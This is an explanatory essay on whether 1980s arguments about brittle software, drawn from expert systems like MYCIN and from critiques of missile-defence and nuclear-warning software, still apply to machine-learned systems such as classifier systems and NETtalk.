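# Brittle Rules and Learned Generalization: Do 1980s Arguments Against Trusting Software Apply to Machine Learning?

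## What did it mean to call a computer program brittle?

A computer program is brittle if it fails outside the cases its designers built it for, usually without any sign that it has left them. In the early 1980s, people began to use the word for expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules of thumb and were among the most admired products of artificial intelligence at the time. Computer scientists who doubted that software could run a defence against nuclear missiles worried about a similar weakness, since its programmers would have to prepare for an attack nobody had ever seen. Engineers now build most AI by adjusting numbers until a program fits a large stock of examples. Whether the old complaint still applies depends on which meaning of "brittle" is intended, because the word covered several different things.

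### Written rules and fitted numbers

A rule-based system is a program whose behaviour people write out as explicit conditions and actions. An expert system is a rule-based system that holds a specialist's rules for one narrow field. One of the best known was MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by members of the team, divides such a program into two main parts. The knowledge base stores the facts and rules, and the inference engine is a general procedure for applying them. The team kept medical knowledge out of MYCIN's inference engine.

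MYCIN grew to about 500 rules. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints one of them in full. It says that if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a strength of belief on a scale from −1 to 1. It is not a probability, though MYCIN's builders based the scheme loosely on probability theory.

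Suppose a laboratory has grown an unidentified organism from a patient's blood. The engine's goal is to identify it, so it retrieves every rule that draws a conclusion about identity, including this one, and checks the conditions. No stain result is on file, so it tries any other rules that could determine the stain. When those yield nothing, it prompts the doctor, who types that the stain is negative. It establishes shape and oxygen in the same way. All three conditions match, so the program records *Bacteroides* at 0.6. If the doctor had been unsure of one answer, the engine would have given the whole premise the certainty of its weakest condition and lowered the 0.6 accordingly. The rule would have failed if the organism had been round, and the engine would have skipped it if the doctor had had no answer to give. The engine then uses the recorded identity in further rules, such as one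 that determines whether the organism needs treatment, and the consultation ends with a drug and a dose.

A learned system gets its behaviour from numbers that a fitting procedure has adjusted to match examples, which people call the training data. A toy case shows the idea. Four children aged 4, 6, 8 and 10 stand 102, 115, 128 and 139 centimetres tall, and a program has to estimate height from age using a straight line:

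height = *a* + *b* × age

Fitting means choosing *a* and *b* to make the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the four measurements as small as possible. The best values are *a* = 77.6 and *b* = 6.2, which put the line within a centimetre of every child's height. For a child of 7, the program returns 121 centimetres, even though nobody wrote a rule for that age and the data included no seven-year-olds. A modern neural network can have billions of adjustable numbers rather than two, but its builders find them on the same principle, by reducing the error on examples.

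Learned systems already existed when MYCIN was new. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy was asked about them after a lecture in 1984. His answer, printed in *Common Sense Reasoning*, was that programs had been learning from experience since the 1950s but could only tune numerical parameters. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for example, found the best values for its parameters and then could not improve further, because no setting of them would produce some of the play Samuel wanted. The height program has the same limitation, because children stop growing and no choice of *a* and *b* will make a straight line climb through childhood and then level off.

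### McCarthy's definition and his two cases

In his lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called nearly all expert systems brittle. He meant that people find it hard to extend them beyond the uses their designers had in mind, and that the programs "usually don't recognize their own limitations". A program could be brittle in this sense and still perform well. Used as intended, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

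The first half of the definition and what MYCIN's builders said about their own design can both be true, though they seem to clash, because they concern different kinds of extension. Van Melle counted it an advantage of rules that people could add, delete or change one without much disturbing the rest. Another rule about another bacterium fits the existing structure. But McCarthy noted that MYCIN's variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients were not really on the list, and adding a single rule would not fix such omissions. MYCIN gathered many facts about the patient at hand, but it could not compare one patient's infection with another's, and McCarthy concluded that it would be hard to modify the program to learn from its own experience.

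McCarthy's first case is the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which medical researchers came to understand only after the Stanford team had finished MYCIN. When a doctor entered a bacterium that was not in the program, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". McCarthy called this stubborn, and the reply is useless as medical advice. But it makes the failure visible, so the doctor knows at once that the program can't help and calls someone else.

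In the other case, McCarthy reported that if MYCIN is told a patient has the cholera bacterium in the intestines, it will "cheerfully recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else". The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die well before the course ended. *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the lecture, explains that the damaged intestine keeps losing fluid while the antibiotic works, and that this fluid loss is what kills. MYCIN's rules went from facts about the patient to a recommended treatment without forecasting what would happen to the patient during it, so the program could not recognize that fluid loss was likely to kill the patient before the treatment was finished.

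This is a silent error, a wrong output that looks right and carries no warning. It is especially hard to catch because every word of the output is defensible and the mistake is an omission. Two of MYCIN's most praised features would not have exposed it. The program could display the rules behind a conclusion, but a doctor who asked for them would have seen sound rules about bacteria and drugs, none of them involving fluid loss. The certainty factors graded the evidence for a conclusion only within what the rules covered, so a high one gave no assurance that the rules covered the patient's main danger.

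The way rules match suggests that unfamiliar inputs can also fail silently. MYCIN displays "Unrecognized response" when somebody types a name it does not have. But doctors consulting it typically did not have a name yet, so they entered the organism as unknown and described its stain and shape. Suppose the organism is a species new to medicine that happens to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic. The rule traced above checks only those three properties, so it will fire and propose *Bacteroides* at 0.6. MYCIN could thus either reject a new germ or misidentify it, depending on whether the doctor entered a name or a description.

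McCarthy did not think either case settled whether MYCIN was useful. A physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treating and would look elsewhere for how to do it. When questioned, he said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. Other experts he had consulted considered the program nowhere near usable outside experiments because it could not recognize its own limitations. The disagreement is about the user, since a silent error does little harm if someone competent reads the output and has time to think about it.

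### Three questions inside one word

The two cases differ in ways that the single word hides, and it helps to pull apart three questions.

*Coverage* is the proportion of cases arising in use that the system handles correctly. Builders of rule-based systems could increase it by adding rules, but this took a lot of work. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed and how they fitted together. Its rules had the same if-then form as MYCIN's, with conditions such as which module to place next and actions such as checking for panel space. The first prototype had roughly 750 rules. More than fifty person-years of further work brought the number to about 3,500, and the program then configured over 97 percent of orders for the VAX-11 line. About a third of the added rules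 dealt with new types of machine, so a company could extend such a program beyond its original scope if it kept funding the work.

*Abruptness* is how sharply performance falls at the edge of what the system covers. The metaphor most plainly suggests this property, since a brittle material snaps where a tough one bends, yet McCarthy's definition leaves it out. MYCIN's performance fell steeply, from expert-level advice for one bacterium to no advice at all for the next. The opposite is graceful degradation, in which performance worsens gradually as inputs become less familiar or parts of the system are damaged.

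*Visibility* is whether a user can tell that the program has failed. The second half of McCarthy's description is about this. Bobrow and colleagues, who built expert systems and were sympathetic to them, also observed that programs like MYCIN concentrate on one task and often contain no statement of where their knowledge stops. XCON's 97 percent figure doesn't measure visibility, because a factory manager could not tell from it whether the remaining orders would come back with a message reporting the failure or with a wrong list of parts.

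A program that does well on one of these questions may do badly on the others. The height program, which is learned, is an example. Its training data stop at age 10, so any answer for an older age is extrapolation, an answer for inputs outside the range of the data. At 12 it returns 152 centimetres, which is about right. At 16 it returns 177, which is too tall for most girls but still an ordinary height. At 40 it returns 326. The program degrades gracefully, in the sense that the error grows little by little, but it never signals that anything is wrong. The gradual growth also makes the error harder to catch, since anyone would question the height at 40 but hardly anyone would question the height at 16. MYCIN's refusal of an unknown bacterium is abrupt and easy to see. The refusal is the safer behaviour, although "brittle" describes it better than it describes the height program's gradual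 error.

### Why missile defence made this a public matter

A doctor stood between MYCIN's output and the patient, but the military systems that Washington began to plan in 1983 would sometimes act without anyone in between. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) began with a televised speech on 23 March, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), in which President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" and ordered a research programme on missile defence. In October the Pentagon's research arm, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), issued a separate plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), to spend about $600 million over five years on machine intelligence. It would begin with an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a battle-management system for an aircraft-carrier group. *Strategic Computing* also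 cited missile defence, which was not among these projects, as an extreme case in which events would move so fast that the defence would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems.

DARPA's planners described an automatic aircraft-tracking radar, used in a recent war, that failed in an unforeseen case. The other side owned the same radar and worked out how to defeat it. Four aircraft approached in a group and split off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all of them. The fix was logically simple, but the forces in the field could not add it to the program. Engineers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and fly it out, which took several days even in an emergency effort.

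DARPA proposed expert systems as the solution. Its planners reasoned that people could change a knowledge base quickly, and so adapt to surprises like this one. The following year, McCarthy called the same kind of program brittle. In terms of the three questions, DARPA was offering faster repair of gaps in coverage, once somebody had noticed them. Faster repair would greatly help a radar crew who will face the same trick next week, but it would be much less useful to a missile defence that may fight only one battle.

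The argument became public in the summer of 1985, when David Parnas, a computer scientist and long-standing military consultant, resigned from an SDI advisory panel on computing. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported his central objection, that nobody could test the software without an actual attack on the United States. Three years later the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study commissioned by Congress, judged that there was a significant probability that such a system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. SDI officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that the country had deployed earlier weapons without complete system tests. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft from McCarthy's files, disputes Parnas by name and holds that no law of computer science rules out reliable missile-defence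 software. Since McCarthy had called expert systems brittle but still thought SDI's programs were feasible, the case against those programs must have rested on more than brittleness in his sense.

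## Which 1980s arguments assumed that every case had to be foreseen?

The computer scientists who criticised nuclear warning systems and missile defence in the mid-1980s mainly complained that programmers could not list in advance every situation the software would meet, and that nobody could test the software in a nuclear war or repair it afterwards. They usually made both complaints together, and most used the same false alarm as their example. The difference matters here because the complaint about foresight may not apply to a learned system, which people do not build from a list of situations. The complaint about testing is about nuclear war, so it applies to any machine.

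### The moon over Greenland

In the autumn of 1960 the US Air Force brought a radar station into limited service at Thule, in Greenland, the first of three that would give at least 15 minutes' warning of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Ray described how the system worked in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history that the Air Force later declassified. The search radars swept two thin fans of radio waves across the sky, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A climbing missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would use its position, course and speed to estimate its path and where it would land.

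On 5 October the moon rose through the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, through the upper one. At NORAD, the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, the display went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. The staff saw that no predicted impacts followed and treated the alarm as false.

The best-known version is more dramatic. Borning (1987) wrote in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that the system had reported a massive attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". Ray gave no percentage. Wright (2015) repeated the figure in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, on the alarm's 55th anniversary, without tracing its source. He also noted that some accounts have the officers calmly checking the system while others describe "a sense of panic". Someone may have converted "level five" into a probability, but without a document from 1960 the figure remains unconfirmed. The claim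 that the system raised its highest alarm over something its designers had overlooked, and that people overruled it, is better supported.

The Air Force's 1957 requirement called for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but it did not list the moon. The station also lacked a tracking radar that was meant to help reduce false alarms, because a shortage of money had kept it out of the first phase of building. After the moonrise, engineers blocked the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Vehicles near the antennas and some maintenance equipment then set off new alarms, and later so did satellites and their fragments. The engineers dealt with each source in turn, finishing with the satellites in July 1961.

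One can read this history as a warning that there will always be another unforeseen case, or as evidence that a year of ordinary operation removes the most common surprises. Borning accepted that routine use would quickly expose an error like the one the moonrise caused. He worried more about how the system would behave in a severe international crisis, which routine use does not include.

### Thompson's complete description

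The newsletter AISB Quarterly printed Henry Thompson's *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* in 1985. Thompson, an AI researcher in Edinburgh, was attacking launch on warning, the policy of firing one's own missiles as soon as sensors report an attack and before any warhead has exploded. His argument has five steps and a conclusion:

1. A computer judges reliably only if its designers have described beforehand every circumstance that could affect the judgement.
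2. Recognising a missile attack is so complex, and depends so much on context, that nobody can complete such a description.
3. The system will therefore sometimes apply a rule in a situation the rule does not fit.
4. Nobody can test the system in its real setting, and a simulation only repeats what the designers had already put into the specification.
5. After a mistaken launch, nobody will be left to correct the error.

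Conclusion: such a system must not act without human supervision, and nobody should deploy it where people cannot supervise it effectively.

Step 1 is the premise that depends on cases being written by hand. Thompson thought the fault would remain even with reliable hardware and software that did exactly what its specification required, because by a specification he meant a set of described situations, each paired with an action. His small example is a billing program that subtracts the units a customer has already paid for from the units used and sends a bill for the difference. If the two are equal, the program sends a bill for £0.00. The arithmetic is correct and the rule is sensible, but nobody had thought about that case. His larger example is the New York blackout of 1965. By his account, every computer monitoring the power grid worked exactly to specification, but the specification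 did not cover that combination of generator problems.

Thompson alternated between calling a complete description "in principle impossible" and calling it "extremely difficult". His remarks about ambiguous sensor readings support the weaker claim. But his verdict on automatic launch, "Not now, not in five years, not ever", depends on the stronger claim, and also on step 1 being true of every possible machine.

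The Thule alarm is evidence that good judgement does not always require a complete description. If nobody had thought about the moon, the officers at NORAD presumably had no instruction about it either. They rejected the alarm because a real attack should have produced predicted impacts, and there were none. They were applying a general expectation to a case nobody had listed. Step 1 is plausible for machines that can act only on situations people have written down, but it does not establish what a machine fitted to examples could do.

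Machine learning does not change steps 4 and 5, because a simulated attack contains only what its makers imagined, whether the program being tested consists of written rules or learned parameters.

### Common sense that nobody could write down

In *The "Strategic Computing Plan"*, Ornstein, Smith and Suchman (1985), members of the Palo Alto group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, criticized DARPA's programme. They challenged the hope that machines could take over critical decisions in war.

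They started from DARPA's own statement that war is becoming less predictable. They argued that coping with the unpredictable takes common sense, which draws on an enormous background of experience in ways nobody can foresee. Someone giving a friend directions to their house doesn't mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres, because the friend will know how to deal with them. No one knows in advance which piece of background knowledge will matter, so attempts to write it all down fail. Expert systems therefore lacked the common sense of a small child, and unanticipated events were liable to trigger "anomalous reactions".

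The argument depends on hand-written cases at one step, where it moves from "nobody can write down the background knowledge" to "the machine will not have it". That was a fair inference about expert systems, which had only the knowledge that people put into them, but it would fail for a machine that learned background knowledge from examples. Whether a machine could do that is an empirical question, and the argument gives no reason to think it impossible.

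They also claimed, much more broadly, that any computer system, "whether or not it incorporates AI", can respond appropriately only in a limited range of situations. As worded, this covers learned systems. It is also true of people, so by itself it gives no reason to prefer a person to a machine. That choice depends on how wide each one's range is and what happens outside it. The article supports the claim with a list of false alarms that had quite different causes: the moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip, and an operator who loaded a training tape onto the wrong drive.

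Foresight was hardly the issue in the chip failure, which Borning described in detail. NORAD tested its links to other command posts by constantly sending filler messages, which had the same form as attack reports but with a zero for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 a chip failed and random digits began to appear in place of the zero. About 100 bomber crews received orders to start their engines. Officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds, partly because they had noticed that different command posts were receiving different information. The messages carried none of the standard error-detecting codes. Engineers use these codes to catch garbled data whatever the cause, so nobody would have needed to foresee that the chip would fail.

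General safeguards of this kind weaken the premise that every case must be foreseen, even for hand-written software. One written check can cover thousands of faults that nobody listed. NORAD's procedures also called for a separate system to confirm any attack, and something that causes a false alarm on radar will seldom cause one on a satellite's heat sensor at the same moment. But a check like this can only show that something is wrong, not supply the right response, and it adds parts that may also fail. Borning's example was the first space shuttle, which had four main computers running identical software and a fifth running a different system. A repair to one timing fault left a 1-in-67 chance that the computers would start out of step, and the launch was delayed when they did.

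Ornstein and colleagues also made an argument that does not depend on how the machine is built. People had always had enough time to catch the false alarms, but faster weapons were taking that time away. They suspected that reliable decisions were impossible in some circumstances, "with computers or with humans". If they are right, replacing expert systems with better programs will not help in those circumstances.

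### Borning and the specification

Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, located the problem in the requirements specification, the document that sets out what a system should do. He wrote that designers must anticipate all the circumstances in which someone might use the system and describe the right action for each, which is unrealistic to expect for a very complex system. People can therefore trust such a system only after long testing in actual use. Warning and control systems cannot be tested this way, because that would require many periods of high alert between the superpowers. He concluded that it would be irresponsible to adopt policies that assume these systems work without failure.

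This is close to Thompson's argument, but Borning claimed less. He said he would not try to prove that failures must occur, only that there was considerable doubt about achieving adequate reliability. He also allowed long use to make up for an incomplete specification, so the premise about foresight supports his conclusion only when combined with the premise about testing. He would have trusted a warning system that had gone through fifty real crises more than one with a longer list of cases.

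The same premise explains why he expected little from program verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. Such a proof compares two formal descriptions, so if nobody thought of the moon when writing the specification, a program that overlooks the moon can still satisfy it. Borning suggested calling the result a proof of "relative consistency". Smith, Ornstein's co-author, likewise wrote in a separate paper that a program may be "proven correct" and still not do what its users intend.

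When a system learns from examples, nobody has to write down the right action for each circumstance, but a complete specification was also needed for judging the finished program. Borning pointed out that any estimate of the errors left in a program requires such a specification to compare it with. Without one, engineers have to rely on trials, and he noted that these assume that testers either know what kinds of input the system will receive or can test it extensively in actual use. The first assumption is still a problem for a learned system, because learning from examples does not tell anyone which cases will arise.

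Borning showed how a precise risk estimate can depend on a short list of foreseen failures. The physicist Richard Garwin favoured a limited ability to launch missiles during an attack, and calculated the risk that stray electrical signals would imitate the coded order to fire. He found that even at 1,000 stray signals a minute, the danger would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic "in a narrow sense" but called it most misleading, because it covered one way of going wrong and ignored many others. Garwin's plan would also have relied on infrared satellites alone, dropping the requirement for two kinds of sensor, which was one of the few protections against causes nobody had listed.

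In a shorter version of the paper, Borning listed three fundamental problems: the failure to think of everything, the impossibility of testing, and the limits of human decision-making in a crisis. Only the first concerns how people write programs.

### Rules added one at a time

David Parnas, whose resignation from the SDI advisory panel had made the dispute public, submitted eight short essays with his letter, including one on artificial intelligence. Parnas (1985) began that essay, in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, by noting that people used the term for two different things. Some meant any use of computers on problems that had previously required human intelligence. Others meant a specific technique, the rule-based programming behind expert systems.

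He attacked the technique. The rules that people report are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, he wrote, so builders work by trial and error, adding a new rule whenever they find a case the old ones do not handle. This usually produces a program whose behaviour is poorly understood and hard to predict. He trusted such a program even less than an ordinary badly structured one: "One never knows when the program will fail." He mentioned XCON, the one success that every discussion of expert systems cited, and said he had read that it had become "a maintenance nightmare". That is compatible with XCON's high success rate, because a program can handle nearly every order and still be so tangled that no one can predict which order it will get wrong.

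He also objected that an expert system for missile defence would need an expert to copy. He doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys by looking at them in ballistic flight.

Parnas's criticism of rule-based programming did not cover everything called AI. He wrote that a speech-recognition program using Bayesian mathematics (a way of updating probabilities as evidence comes in) would count as AI because of the problem it solved, but would not use the rule-based technique. He had seen outstanding work on such problems, and the best of it used ordinary scientific methods. So his complaint about patching rules together does not apply to statistical programs, including those fitted to data. He still expected no help from them with SDI, where he saw nothing "so magic" that it would solve the problem.

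His conclusion may also be true of learned systems, but for a different reason. Nobody adds rules to a neural network one case at a time, but its failures may still be unpredictable, because a person cannot easily find out when it will fail by looking through a billion fitted numbers.

Statistical methods do not automatically remove the need for a list, either, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a warning program considers two explanations for a radar echo, an attack and random noise, and treats them as equally likely beforehand. If an attack would produce this echo 999 times as often as noise would, Bayes' theorem gives the attack a probability of

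999 / (999 + 1) = 99.9 percent.

Now add the moon. Say it would produce the echo just as often as an attack would, but is 1,000 times as likely to be there in the first place. The weights become 999 for an attack, 1 for noise and 999,000 for the moon, and the probability of an attack drops to

999 / 1,000,000 = about 0.1 percent.

There is no evidence that the computer at Thule calculated anything like this. But the example shows how a statistical program with no rules of thumb can assign near certainty to a badly wrong answer because a person left one explanation off its list. Thompson's premise can therefore apply to some statistical programs that Parnas's criticism does not cover, depending on whether people had to name the possibilities in advance.

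Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist and AI pioneer who had become a critic of the field, connected expert systems with missile defence. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, he cited the moon alarm as an event the programmer had not anticipated, and held that expert systems greatly magnified the potential for similar errors because they separate experts from the unforeseen consequences of their decisions. The expert supplies the rules, which are then applied in situations the expert never sees. In his paper *Thinking Machines*, Winograd traced the problem to a philosophy of "patchwork rationalism" and compared the resulting intelligence to bureaucracy. A clerk who applies a regulation to a case its drafters never imagined is in much the same position as the program that sent out a bill for £0.00.

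The moon is a weak example for the point about magnification. It set off a false alarm in a warning system years before anyone built expert systems for military use, so the alarm shows what ordinary software could do but not that expert systems would be worse. The point about separation is better, and it doesn't depend on written rules, because the people who supply examples to a learned system are as far from the consequences of its use as the people who write rules.

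### What the defenders replied

DARPA's planners agreed with much of the diagnosis. In passages that Ornstein and colleagues quoted, the planners wrote that computers "with inflexible logic" were of limited value in unpredictable battles, and called for a new "quantum" level of capability. By Ornstein and colleagues' account, the planners promised machines that could adapt to "unanticipated enemy behavior in the field". DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, went further at a Senate hearing in April 1984. When Joseph Biden began a question by supposing that the president made a mistake, Cooper interrupted: "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake."

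If a machine could adapt to unforeseen situations, the premise that every case had to be foreseen would be false. DARPA said it needed this ability, but it planned to achieve it largely with expert systems, which adapt only after a person notices a surprise and changes the rules. Ornstein and colleagues rightly complained that the plan gave no argument for relying on automatic decisions.

The Eastport group, the panel that Parnas had left, gave a more careful reply in its December 1985 report to the head of SDI. It judged the software feasible if designers gave up tight central control. It proposed that groups of weapons fight largely on their own, with little coordination. Each group's software would be smaller and simpler, and engineers could test the parts and infer from them how the whole would perform. The panel also faulted SDI's contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first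 and treating the software as something to add later.

This mainly answers the complaints about size and testing. It does little to reduce the need for foresight, because each group would still have to tell warheads from decoys that no one had yet seen. Inferring how the whole system will behave from how its parts behave is also risky if the parts can fail together. Parnas had written that software could keep working through partial failures only if engineers could predict the likely failures from past history, the failures were rare and independent of one another, and the system had spare capacity and deadlines it could safely miss. He thought missile defence met none of these conditions. Independence is the hardest to achieve against an opponent, because if every group runs the same program, a decoy that fools one will probably fool them all.

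Parnas also gave the plainest account of why correction in use mattered so much. Helicopters carried programmers out to Navy ships to change software, and in Vietnam people found debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. Military software became reliable through such repairs, he argued, and a nuclear war would be over too soon for any. Like Thompson's fifth step, this would be just as true of a program that nobody had written by hand. (His separate argument that a tiny change of input can cause a large change in a program's behaviour concerns the mathematics of software and not the list of cases.)

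The table sorts the premises by whether each would still apply if nobody had written out the cases a system should handle.

| Premise | Argued by | Does it depend on hand-written cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable judgement requires a complete prior description of the circumstances | Thompson | Yes |
| The specification must state the right action for every circumstance | Borning | Yes |
| A machine lacks common sense because nobody can write common sense down | Ornstein and colleagues | Yes |
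| Builders patch a program by adding a rule for each case they missed | Parnas | Yes |
| Designers must make assumptions about weapons and decoys they have never seen | Parnas | Partly: examples can replace written assumptions, but someone must have the examples |
| Simulated tests contain only what people thought to include | Thompson, Borning | No |
| Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions before it is needed | Parnas, Thompson, Borning | No |
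| Nobody can correct errors during or after the one use that matters | Parnas, Thompson | No |
| The system does not signal that it has passed its limits | Borning | No |
| People have too little time to check the output | Ornstein and colleagues, Borning | No |
| The people who supply the knowledge are absent when the system acts on it | Winograd, in Time | No |

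## Did anyone in the 1980s expect learning to cure brittleness?

Thompson, Borning and the other critics wrote as if people would have to describe every case a machine should handle. Other researchers were already building programs that learned from examples or practice, and some of them said this would cure brittleness. By 1989, experiments had shown that these programs did well on new examples that resembled their training data, but hardly anyone had tested them on examples that were less similar. Critics replied that learning was the wrong place to start, or that a machine might learn something other than what its trainers intended.

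### Denning and the designer's blind spots

Denning (1988), in *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems*, blamed brittleness on the way people write rules. Denning, a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, took from Winograd and Fernando Flores the idea that a rule is an observer's description of skilled action and always leaves out part of the skill. Designers also cannot specify a procedure for what he called the "unknown unknown", the things they do not realise they do not know. A medical program written before anyone understood the immune system would have had a blind spot for every immune disease and, unlike medical researchers, could not have discovered the gap.

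Denning imagined a designer who has to build a robot that hits home runs. The designer will want to calculate the ball's path and write rules for the swing. Denning supposed that professional players would say something like "the ball was just hanging in the air", which is useless as a specification. He suggested a robot that swings at pitches, keeps track of its results and gradually builds up experience. His real example was speech recognition. He wrote that designers had failed with rules for turning sound into text and were making progress with systems that learned from samples of speech. Parnas had made a similar exception for statistical methods. Denning gave no error rates for either kind of system.

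This explains why a written description will have gaps, but not why a learned system would have fewer. Somebody still chooses what the robot's sensors measure and which pitches it practises on. In the medical example, a program fitted to patient records might pick out a cluster of symptoms before anyone could explain it, but only if doctors had recorded those symptoms. Otherwise the records would have the same gap as the rules. Denning concluded cautiously that learning systems were "more likely to be successful" where expert systems had failed, and he said the same of systems that organise information for a human expert to interpret.

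### Holland's competing rules

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, announced his aim in the title of a 1986 chapter, "Escaping Brittleness". In a book from the same year, he and his co-authors said that his "classifier systems" could perform and learn 'without the "brittleness" characteristic of most expert systems in AI'. Holland kept the if-then rules of an expert system, but nobody had to write them. Bull and Kovacs, in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, describe how the 1986 version worked:

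1. The program starts with random rules. Each has a condition and an action made of the symbols 0, 1 and #, and a # in a condition matches either digit. When a message arrives as a string of digits, every rule whose condition matches it becomes a candidate.
2. Each candidate makes a bid, which is a small constant × the rule's specificity × its fitness. Specificity is the share of the condition that is not #, and fitness is a running score of how useful the rule has been. The program picks a winner at random, with chances proportional to the bids.
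3. The winner's bid goes to the rules that won on the previous step. If the environment gives a reward, the rule that produced the last action receives it. In this way, credit for a success gradually passes back to the rules that prepared the way for it.
4. From time to time, a genetic algorithm copies two rules, favouring fit ones. It swaps their endings at a random point, occasionally changes a symbol, and puts the two new rules in place of existing ones, usually weak ones.

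Suppose the constant is 0.1 and the message is 101. A general rule with the condition 1## and a fitness of 30 bids 0.1 × 1/3 × 30 = 1. A rule with the exact condition 101 and a fitness of 20 bids 0.1 × 1 × 20 = 2, so it wins two times out of three. If the message 110 then arrives for the first time, only the general rule matches, so it acts alone. The program therefore has a default for a case nobody listed, whereas an expert system might have had no rule to apply.

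The default may be wrong, though, and nothing marks it as a guess. The program corrects a bad default by acting on it, missing rewards, and lowering the default's fitness. That is a reasonable way to learn a task that comes up thousands of times, but not one that comes up only once.

According to Bull and Kovacs, researchers also struggled to make Holland's full system behave as he had envisaged, and interest faded until Stewart Wilson introduced simpler versions in the mid-1990s. They also describe a 1989 analysis by Smith and Valenzuela-Rendón, who found that a standard genetic algorithm tended to keep only the rules that earned the most reward, rather than the full set a task needed. Making similar rules share their rewards solved this in two of three test problems. A rule for a rare emergency would be especially at risk of being dropped, since it might earn no reward for a long time.

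### An expert's rules against learned rules

Ryszard Michalski and his colleague Chilausky had already compared hand-written and learned rules in 1980, at the University of Illinois. They wanted a program that could diagnose soybean diseases from things a grower could observe without a microscope, such as spots on the leaves or the amount of rain. They wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' accounts of how they made a diagnosis. A learning program produced the other set from 290 diagnosed cases covering 15 diseases. Both sets then had to diagnose 340 other cases. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, gave the results:

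| | Expert's rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis somewhere on the program's list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The learned system in this experiment was also rule-based. Its rule for purple seed stain, for instance, listed conditions on the seeds, leaves and rainfall that anyone could read. So the improvement came from learning the rules from examples, without a neural network.

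Both versions could also decline to answer. The program scored how well each rule matched the plant, from 0 to 1, and offered a diagnosis only above a threshold (0.65 for the expert's rules and 0.80 for the learned ones). Going by the percentages, the expert's rules gave no diagnosis in about 7 of the 340 cases and put the wrong disease first in about 89. The learned rules always gave a diagnosis and put the wrong disease first in about 8. The expert's rules mostly failed here by giving a wrong answer, although the list of alternatives usually included the right one.

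The test did not cover unfamiliar diseases, because every plant in it had one of the same 15. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) passed on notes by Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham, who could not reproduce the results for the expert's rules from the public copy of the cases. That copy wrongly listed 144 plants as having fallen over despite having normal stems, probably because someone had swapped "yes" and "no". The failure to reproduce the results may therefore be due to errors in the copy rather than a problem with the experiment.

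Edwards also found that the two sets of rules contradicted each other about the disease Phyllosticta leaf spot. The expert's rule called for normal or high rainfall, and the learned rule for normal or low rainfall. The public cases matched the learned rule, but a second file from Michalski matched the expert's. Edwards could not tell which was right. If the public cases were wrong, the learning program had picked up an error from its examples and scored higher on the test because the test cases contained the same error.

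### Damage and unfamiliar words

The best-known promise came from research on neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes that revived interest in these networks and listed graceful degradation among their advantages. Graceful degradation means both that a network can tolerate damage, because its knowledge is spread over many units and connections, and that it can tolerate unfamiliar inputs, because similar inputs tend to produce similar activity inside it.

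A system can tolerate damage without being able to handle new inputs. For example, a program could store three copies of a pronunciation dictionary and use whatever pronunciation at least two of them agree on. It would still work after losing any one copy, but it would have no pronunciation for a word that isn't in the dictionary.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, tested both abilities in a network called NETtalk. It took in seven letters at a time and produced the speech sound for the middle one. The standard version had 80 units between its inputs and outputs, and 18,629 adjustable weights. After each word, a procedure called back-propagation adjusted each weight slightly, based on how much it had contributed to the error. The first training text was 1,024 words of a young child's speech. After 50 passes through it, the network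 got 95 percent of the sounds right.

For the damage test, Sejnowski and Rosenberg added a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to every weight in a well-trained network. The weights had an average size of 0.8 and changed by 0.25 on average, yet performance hardly suffered. Larger changes degraded performance gradually. If the damage was not too severe, the network relearned much faster than it had learned the first time.

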